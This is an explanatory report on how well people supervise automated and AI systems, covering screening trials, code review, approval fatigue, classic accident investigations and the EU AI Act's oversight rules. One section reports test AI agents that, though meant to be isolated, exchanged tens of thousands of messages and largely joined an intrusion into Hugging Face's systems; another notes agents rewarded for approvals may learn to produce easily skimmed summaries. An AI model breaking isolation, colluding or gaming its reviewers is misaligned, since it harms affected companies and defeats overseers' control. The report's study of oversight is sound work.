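The benefit may also have grown with practice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, radiologists in the AI group found about 20% more cancers among the first 80,033 women and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to trust the AI as they saw the test results of women they had recalled. This explanation fits Berger and colleagues' argument that people need feedback to work well with AI, but the increase from 20% to 29% could also be due to chance.

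### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study more than four times as large as MASAI. Two radiologists continued to read every examination. The AI labelled more than half of the examinations "normal". When a radiologist saw nothing suspicious in an image that the AI rated as highly suspicious, a "safety net" displayed an alert requesting a second look.

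Each radiologist decided, one examination at a time, whether to use the AI software, so women were not assigned to groups at random. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists used the software. Radiologists used it more often for examinations that the AI had labelled normal, so the two groups differed from the start. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting examinations according to the AI's prediction and the pair of radiologists who read them.

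| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, simple count | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, simple count | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction more than doubles the apparent benefit and turns an increase in recalls into a slight decrease. The correction is reasonable, and a check with a dummy treatment found no sign of remaining bias, but radiologists may have had other, unrecorded reasons for choosing the AI. MASAI needed no such correction because random assignment had made its groups alike. Some PRAIM researchers are also affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the AI.

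In PRAIM, the safety net displayed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of them, and 204 of these women had cancer, about one in eight of all the cancers found in the AI group. This is relevant to self-repair, although the radiologists needed an outside prompt to correct themselves. They also recalled 1,905 women despite a "normal" label, and 20 of these women had cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations the AI labelled normal. Radiologists would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without AI, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. But the calculation can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. To count those, researchers would have to follow the women until their next screening, as Gommers and colleagues did.

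Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination labelled normal and 30 seconds on one without a label. The examinations labelled normal may have been easier to read, or the label may have led radiologists to look less carefully. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right because they could not measure reading times in the group without AI.

### Colonoscopies without AI

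Doctors who get used to help from AI may do worse without it, as Bainbridge would have expected. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect in colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers compared examinations from before that date with later ones done without AI.

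Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The decline remained when the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

According to Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the later examinations that used AI were chosen at random, so doctors could not have reserved it for difficult patients. But all four centres introduced AI, and without a similar group of centres that continued without it, anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against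 concluding that AI alone was responsible. He notes that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been overworked.

Another figure from the study supports his caution. When doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. AI usually raises the detection rate, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time. No one re-examined the patients to count the adenomas that doctors had missed.

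Even if AI did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors were experienced, and a few months is a short time to lose a skill. They may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively when none could appear. If so, their attention might return after a few days without AI, and they would not need the practice it takes to regain a lost skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different study by Okumura and colleagues, even describes a "reassuring signal" that doctors learn from the AI over time.

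The Polish study is relevant to how precisely people work without the machine, and to fatigue if workload was the real cause. An accounts manager could run a better test by measuring how many errors each clerk catches without the agent, giving the agent to half the clerks, chosen at random, and repeating the measurement a year later.

### Approving an agent's requests

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of such requests. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would have approved just as many, so this figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. To judge how well users supervised the agent, researchers would need to know how many harmful requests they approved.

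*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving. This can happen even when they aren't tired, because a long series of harmless requests gives them little reason to read the next one. The paper also cites research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

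Anthropic also published figures on how supervision changes with experience. New users let Claude Code work without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.

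With experience, many people seem to move from being in the loop to being on the loop. This may be a sensible use of attention, because someone who no longer has to read every request can follow the work as a whole. However, people who persist for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start, and they may give the agent harder tasks. The figures also don't show how many interruptions came in time. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but a payment clerk who interrupts a transfer ten seconds late may not get the money back.

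### Twice the code, fewer comments

Software companies keep detailed records of human review. A programmer who wants to change the software submits a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before merging the change into the shared code. If a merged change causes trouble, someone can revert (undo) it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study used company records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Average output rose from 21 pull requests per month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

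| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Combined with the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of pull requests without any human review increased roughly ninefold. The number with a written comment rose by about two thirds, so reviewers were not doing less work than before.

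He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat", although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly. On an optimistic reading, review by people or AI was still catching the errors.

But a steady merge rate is weak evidence of steady quality if reviewers have become more lenient. Colleagues also revert a faulty change only if they notice the error after the merge. Suppose 2% of merged changes contain a serious error and colleagues later notice half of these, so they revert 1% of all changes. If the error rate doubles to 4% but colleagues, who now read less of the code, notice only a quarter of the errors, they still revert 1%. The share of changes with an unnoticed error has tripled, from 1% to 3%.

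There are also innocent explanations. AI may have written code with fewer errors, leaving less for reviewers to catch, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. Programmers can also repair a faulty change with a new one instead of reverting it. The researchers found that, after accounting for how busy programmers were, they were no more likely than usual to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. But the researchers could not tell whether a fix involved the same files. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but that slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, remains possible.

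In this study, AI made it faster to write code, but people still needed time to understand it. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge than others of similar size by the same author.

Other evidence suggests that the decline in review varies widely between organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may have caused it. The review rate for "fleet operators", a group with especially strong signs of automation, fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before AI agents were in use.

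*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), by contrast, found that almost no pull requests went through unreviewed in the typical project, whether people or agents had written them. Its researchers calculated a rate for each project first so that a few huge projects could not dominate the result. In the projects that did skip reviews, people let through 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. They were apparently saving their attention for riskier changes.

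### Who counted, and what they could not count

| Evidence | Who decided where AI was used | Source of the data | Count of missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Chance | Public screening programme | Cancers in the next two years |
| PRAIM | The radiologists | Public screening programme; AI's maker among the authors' affiliations | None |
| Colonoscopy study | The four centres, then chance | The same centres | None |
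| Claude Code figures | The users | The company that sells the agent | None |
| He and colleagues | The developers | The company's records, analysed by outside researchers | Reverts and later fixes only |

MASAI provides the strongest evidence because random assignment made the groups comparable and the researchers could later use Sweden's cancer registries to find out what screening had missed. A randomised trial in a software company would also make the groups comparable, but its researchers would have no count of undetected errors and would still have to rely on reverts.

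Company data have the advantage of covering ordinary work over long periods, and they are available sooner than trial results. Sweden's trial began in 2021 and its main result appeared in 2026, when hospitals could already choose newer AI systems than the one tested. He and colleagues published within three months of their last data. The company took no part in their analysis and no employee was an author, but other researchers can't check the results because the data are confidential. Anthropic sells Claude Code and also decides which figures about its users to publish.

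The results of even a good trial may not apply elsewhere. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that MASAI tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, and that its radiologists had moderate to high experience. Without AI, Swedish radiologists in MASAI recalled only 1.9% of women, compared with about 3.8% for German radiologists in PRAIM, so the same AI might affect the two groups' decisions differently.

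Findings about general-purpose learned models may apply even less well to new settings. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that results for a system built for one task, such as reading mammograms, can apply elsewhere because the task and the definition of success stay the same. A large language model can take on almost any task, often without an agreed standard for a good answer. Their preprint is about policing and does not test its argument, but the distinction is useful for the payment agent. The agent's error rate in reading invoice amounts may well be similar at another company with similar invoices, but its success in judging whether a supplier's explanation is honest could be quite different.

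The accounts department also has no equivalent of a cancer registry. If the manager counts suppliers' complaints, she will learn about only some of the errors that the agent made and the clerk approved.

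## Accident and incident reports

When a supervised machine kills someone or loses a fortune, the error is too large to overlook, and investigators can often reconstruct what the machine and its supervisors did, sometimes to a fraction of a second. Because investigators work backwards from one known failure, they can learn a great deal about how it happened but very little about how often such failures occur.

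### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a US Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an incoming Scud missile. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the US Congress's auditors at the GAO, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To predict where a Scud would be next, the software had to convert this count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits (0.000110011001100...), just as one third does in decimal. The computer could store only 24 binary digits, so it cut off the rest and multiplied by a number that was slightly too small. Arnold's *The Patriot Missile Failure* (2000) gives the difference as about 0.000000095. There are 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000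 tenths of a second in 100 hours, so the error after that time was:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 = 0.34 seconds

This error always went in the same direction, so von Neumann's square-root rule, which assumes random errors, doesn't apply. If each tenth of a second had added a random error of that size, the total after 100 hours would typically have been about 0.0002 seconds.

After detecting a possible Scud, the Patriot system calculated a small area, called the range gate, where the missile should appear next, and ignored everything outside it. An error in the time used for this calculation put the range gate in the wrong place.

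| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the range gate had shifted by half its width and the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. GAO's distances imply a missile speed of 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far too much for the system to track the missile.

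The mathematics is correct but doesn't fully explain the failure. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, points out that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If the software had converted both times in the same slightly wrong way, the errors would have almost cancelled. But during the war, programmers had added a more accurate conversion without inserting it everywhere it was needed. The software then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled and the full 0.34 seconds remained in the result.

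The Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, had two weeks' warning. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. It released corrected software on 16 February, but did not use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long, because officials assumed nobody would run a battery long enough for tracking to fail. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

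Until then, the crew could have solved the problem by switching the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Doing this every eight hours would have taken up about 0.3% of the operating time. Resting the system for an hour with the clock still running would have increased the error. A machine that doesn't tire can therefore still get worse the longer it runs, if some quantity inside it keeps growing. The remedy is to reset that quantity, much as a new session clears an AI agent's context.

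### 45 minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router went wrong as soon as the stock market opened. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the cause to a software update in the preceding days. A technician had copied the new software to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work.

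The eighth server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched this function on. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that stopped the function when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. When customers' orders arrived with the signal, the server therefore kept buying and selling after the orders were complete.

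Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders in about 45 minutes. Those orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 per second on average. Knight was left with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion and lost over $460 million on them, or about $10 million for each minute the router kept running.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. This account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Technicians then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse.

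Most of the human delay was thus in diagnosis, so a faster reaction to an alarm would have helped little. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a constant rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Only automation can enforce a limit that quickly, and conventional automation is enough.

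The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls on the router, including one that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. It also found no procedures for when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system. An accounts department could apply a similar check to its payment agent by having separate software block any second payment for an invoice. The clerk could then investigate why the agent had tried to pay twice without having to rush.

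### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system controlled the car. The operator in the driver's seat was on the loop, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

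| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and fails to predict her path |
| 1.2 | It recognises an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
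| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away, at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The system detected the pedestrian early enough but never identified her as one. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

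The one-second pause was meant to prevent violent braking after false alarms. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the system did not brake hard even to soften the impact. It relied on the operator to intervene but did not alert her when the pause began. The alert came when the car was less than four metres from the pedestrian. Drivers in takeover experiments needed an average of 2.7 seconds to respond, so an operator who waited for this alert could not have reacted in time.

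The NTSB calculated that if the operator had been watching the road, she would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, and concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data did not support this.

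NTSB found no evidence that the operator was tired. She had been at the wheel for about 45 minutes, after an opportunity for seven hours' sleep the night before. The case is therefore much more informative about monitoring than about fatigue. NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, citing experiments in which people overlooked the failures of reliable machines. This is plausible, since she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. But she put the phone in place before the drive began, so her distraction was not simply a gradual loss of attention during a dull drive, and experiments that forbid phones can't measure the temptation to use one.

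The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors they listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, its failure to address complacency, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. It filmed the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

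Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. With the factory braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the true result might have been worse. Even so, a simple automatic backup might have saved her after both the driving system and the operator had failed.

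### Landing on the Hudson

In Tempe, the person who was supposed to step in when the machine failed did not. NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) describes a well-known case in which people did. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of birds about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The pilots landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board got out, five of them with serious injuries.

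The pilots had three and a half minutes between the bird strike and the water landing. FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* recounts that the captain asked his first officer during the descent whether he had any ideas, and the first officer had none. By then they had given up on reaching a runway and were preparing to land on the water, a goal no autopilot was pursuing. Nobody repaired the engines, so this was recovery from a fault rather than self-repair.

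The flight-control software had the narrower task of helping to prevent a stall. An aircraft stalls if the angle between its wings and the oncoming air becomes too large, so the software limits that angle even when the pilot pulls back hard on the control stick. The captain could therefore concentrate on where to land, with less risk of stalling on the way.

The same protection also restricted him just before touchdown, when he pulled back to raise the nose and soften the landing, and the software weakened his command. According to a passage from the accident report, quoted on a pilots' forum in *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, the plane was still about 3.5 degrees below the maximum angle. With more freedom he might have landed more gently, but he would also have had to judge that margin himself in the last few seconds. The NTSB recommended that airlines flying Airbus aircraft teach pilots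 how this protection can change the aircraft's response. Without that training, a pilot may first learn during an emergency that the aircraft isn't fully following his commands.

In a press release, the NTSB credited the outcome to good visibility, calm water and nearby ferries as well as skill. The ferries rescued everyone within 20 minutes. The aircraft also happened to carry equipment for flights over water that the rules did not require on that route. If the pilots had made the same decisions on a foggy night, those decisions might have been cited as human error.

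### 1,200 agents in July 2026

Speed made Knight's error expensive. AI agents can also produce more activity than people can follow. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

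The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Detailed reports followed more than five weeks later.

A person who spent ten seconds on each of 70,000 messages would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them once. A supervisor with access to every message may still have no realistic chance of following the conversation. For the payment clerk, a complete log of what several agents wrote to each other is useful for an investigation afterwards, but she can't supervise the agents by reading it.

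Unlike the evidence in the older cases, this evidence comes from the company that ran the test and from outside researchers, who don't have the legal powers of an agency such as the NTSB.

### Missing denominators

Unlike observers in nuclear simulators, accident investigators usually have no count of successes. For the Tempe crash, the NTSB does report that Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times. In an ordinary random sample, one fatal crash in 50,000 runs would be consistent with a true rate between about one in 9,000 and one in 2 million. But people looked up the number of runs because there had been a crash. Routes without a crash attract no investigation, so a rate calculated this way tends to be too high.

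Even an accurate crash rate wouldn't show how reliable the operators were, because it leaves out the dangerous mistakes they corrected in time. Comparing the rescue on the Hudson with the failure in Tempe also doesn't show that pilots are better supervisors than test drivers, because both cases are famous for how they ended.

Investigators also know the outcome, which makes warnings look clearer than they were. In a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, people who had been told how a historical episode ended rated that ending as more likely than people who had not been told did. At Knight, a system sent staff 97 emails before the market opened. The emails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled", Power Peg being the old function. The SEC called them a potential opportunity to fix the problem in time, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read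 them when they arrived. To judge how noticeable the emails were, we would need to know how many similar ones staff received on days when nothing went wrong.

Flight 1549 led to a similar dispute. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that tests showed the captain could have returned safely to LaGuardia. Airbus said a return was technically feasible but that the pilots had made the right decision. The pilots in the successful simulations turned back immediately because they already knew what had happened. When investigators ran a simulation with a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and choosing a response, the aircraft did not reach the runway.

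An investigation's purpose also influences what it finds. The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign blame. The SEC's order (2013) concerns violations of trading rules, and Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying most of the findings. The GAO investigated whether software had caused the failure at Dhahran. It did not have to establish whether a Patriot with a correct clock would have destroyed the Scud, and Skeel mentions serious doubts about how well Patriots could hit Scuds.

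Successful rescues are the hardest to count because they often leave nothing to investigate. One Uber operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle in the test car's lane, steered away and hit a parked car. Without that collision, the event would probably not have been among the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded in the 18 months or so before the Tempe crash. Uber did ask operators to mark each takeover on a tablet and say whether it had been critical, so companies can collect such events. A clerk who notices a forged invoice and rejects the payment prevents a loss, but unless she records the reason, her manager will see one more rejected payment and may count it as a delay.

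## Rules and design methods for human oversight

Some industries have rules that adapt a supervisor's job to human limits. They govern how quickly she can be required to act, how long she may watch a screen or how many hours she may be on duty.

### Minutes to act, minutes to watch, hours on duty

Some accidents in a nuclear plant develop faster than a crew can reliably diagnose them. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements therefore call for automatic safety actions wherever a prompt and reliable response is necessary. In other cases, designers may rely on operators if the operators have enough time between detecting the event and having to act. Under German standards for reactor protection, the design should generally not depend on manual safety actions in the first 30 minutes.

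Half an hour gives a crew time to diagnose the fault, but the diagnosis may still be wrong. The crews that Woods studied in simulators never corrected a wrong diagnosis by themselves. During that half hour, the automatic systems protect the plant regardless of what the crew believes is happening.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2016), which contains the EU's detailed rules on aviation security, limits how long airport screeners can review X-ray images without a break. Those who screen cabin baggage "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images" and must then stop reviewing images for at least 10 minutes. The same limits apply to hold baggage and cargo, but only while images arrive without interruption.

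The provision contains no explanation for the 20-minute limit. The limit is shorter than the half hour after which Mackworth's participants missed noticeably more signals, so it fits the laboratory evidence. Three screeners working in rotation can keep two screens staffed. They need a break only from images, so they can spend the 10 minutes searching bags or directing passengers.

Under Part 117 of the US aviation regulations, airline pilots flying without relief pilots may be on duty for up to 9 to 14 hours, depending on when they start and how many flights they make. A pilot who reports at 2 a.m. may work for up to 9 hours, while one who reports at 8 a.m. for one or two flights may work for up to 14. Pilots must have 10 hours of rest beforehand, including the opportunity for 8 hours of uninterrupted sleep. The limits exist because fatigue, which the regulations attribute to lack of sleep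 or increased physical activity, can reduce alertness and the ability to fly safely.

The Federal Aviation Administration exempted cargo airlines from its pilot fatigue rule because it expected the costs to exceed the benefits. Cargo pilots get just as tired, so limits on working hours depend both on fatigue and on how much safety a regulator thinks is worth paying for.

These limits are easy to enforce because inspectors can check them all with a clock. But they are crude, since a screener may be inattentive in her fifth minute, and a pilot who had time to sleep may have lain awake. The payment clerk has no such limit, and the EU's law on AI does not set one.

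### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for recruitment, credit scoring or law enforcement. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but the Act's article on human oversight is still a useful checklist for the agent's manager.

According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A provider is the company that puts the system on the market, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

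- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

Organisations have to make these abilities possible. *EU AI Act Human Oversight* notes that a separate provision, Article 26(2), makes the deployer responsible for overseers' competence, training, authority and support. A clerk who could see only the agent's summary of an invoice could not interpret it properly, however hard she tried.

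Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, since the training that Skitka and colleagues tested did not reduce errors of omission. A stop button helps only if someone recognises when to press it. Knight Capital, for example, had no procedures for deciding when to disconnect its router.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Requiring separate checks matters because the nurses in Westbrook's study hardly ever checked independently. However, EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong identification can do great harm.

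These requirements do not apply yet. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The delay applies to all of Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, including Article 14, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

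The extra time may be necessary, because it is unclear how anyone will test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limitations well enough. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but she would have to measure how many of the system's errors the overseers catch to find out whether oversight works. Article 14 doesn't specify how many are enough.

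### Responsibility without ability

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and finds two flaws. The policies rely on people to oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. They also make flawed or controversial algorithms seem acceptable, because a government agency can point to the official who supposedly checks each decision.

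The official may then take the blame for errors she had little chance of catching. The vendor designed the algorithm and the agency chose it, but her name is on the approval. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. They did not charge Uber, although investigators had listed its poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The operator had neglected her job, so she was not merely a scapegoat, but punishing her did not change a job that required one person to watch a usually reliable machine for hours.

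Time pressure can create the same problem in an office. Ford School's *In the Media* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule. If the payment clerk has to approve 300 payments before lunch and one turns out to be fraudulent, the log will show that she approved it, but probably not that her manager had allowed her less than a minute for each.

Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government.

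People sometimes improve on a machine's decisions, so Green's claim about human ability is too broad if it means they never do. In Cabrera's experiments, people improved on the AI's accuracy for bird images but lowered it for hotel reviews, so nobody can assume that adding a person helps. Green would therefore require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show that research supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then review the justification before the agency could go ahead.

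### Conditions for effective oversight

In two 2026 papers, researchers accepted much of this criticism and tried to state what overseers need. Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for monitoring and two for intervening. The table applies them to the payment clerk.

| Condition | Question | What the clerk needs |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Does she have the right information in time? | Access to the original invoice and the supplier's payment history |
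| Information detection | Can she notice what matters? | A screen on which a changed account number stands out |
| Information interpretation | Does she understand what it means? | Knowledge that fraudsters often ask for a change of account |
| Oversight capability | Can she act on it? | Authority to reject a payment, and the skill and willingness to do so |
| Intervention feasibility | Is there an action that would work? | A payment that has not left the bank and can wait |

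A single missing condition can make the others useless. At Knight Capital, senior staff had the information and detected the problem but couldn't interpret it in time.

Better displays can help with detection and interpretation. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend showing each value next to past and expected values. For example, a marathon runner's resting heart rate may set off a hospital alarm, but a nurse who sees his usual rate can tell that the alarm is irrelevant. The clerk's screen could likewise show the proposed account number beside those on the supplier's last ten payments. Jalaeian and colleagues drew their recommendations from a review of 120 articles and revised them after 21 practitioners used them to evaluate designs and gave feedback. This suggests that designers can apply the advice,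 but it doesn't establish how many more errors people catch.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. The clerk works in real time and stops individual payments. Developers look at results over weeks and can retrain or redesign the system, while compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. This division is useful because some problems are visible only in totals. If a clerk sees 200 payments a day and the agent's error rate rises from 1% to 2%, the average rises from two errors a day to four. She could easily mistake this for a couple of bad days, but the increase would stand out in a monthly report.

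Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a design flaw on paper, the risk that two designated overseers would each leave the checking to the other. The researchers did not count errors, so the trials can't show that oversight improved.

Mitchell and colleagues propose more specific measures. The clerk could record her own decision before seeing the agent's proposal, so that the proposal doesn't influence her. The manager could choose overseers who gain nothing from an approval, and stop rewarding people for the number of payments they approve. He could also check whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, which may mean that people have stopped reading.

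Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers has dangers. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and people may adjust their behaviour to the measure. For example, a clerk who knows that her manager times her reviews can leave an invoice open while she makes tea.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn against using approvals as a measure of quality when training agents. A tired reviewer tends to accept a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers reward the agent for these approvals, it may produce more such summaries, which would make the next reviewer's job harder.

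Some tasks may not meet the conditions under any design. Relins and Birks contrast a risk score with an analysis written by a language model. A police officer can combine a score with facts the software doesn't have. But to find the errors in a written analysis, she must already know the correct analysis or work it out herself, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

This argument is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. If the agent reports a discount clause on page 40 of a contract, the clerk can read that page. But if the agent reports that the contract contains no discount, she has to read the whole contract to be sure. The argument is strongest for omissions and for judgements that nobody can check against a document.

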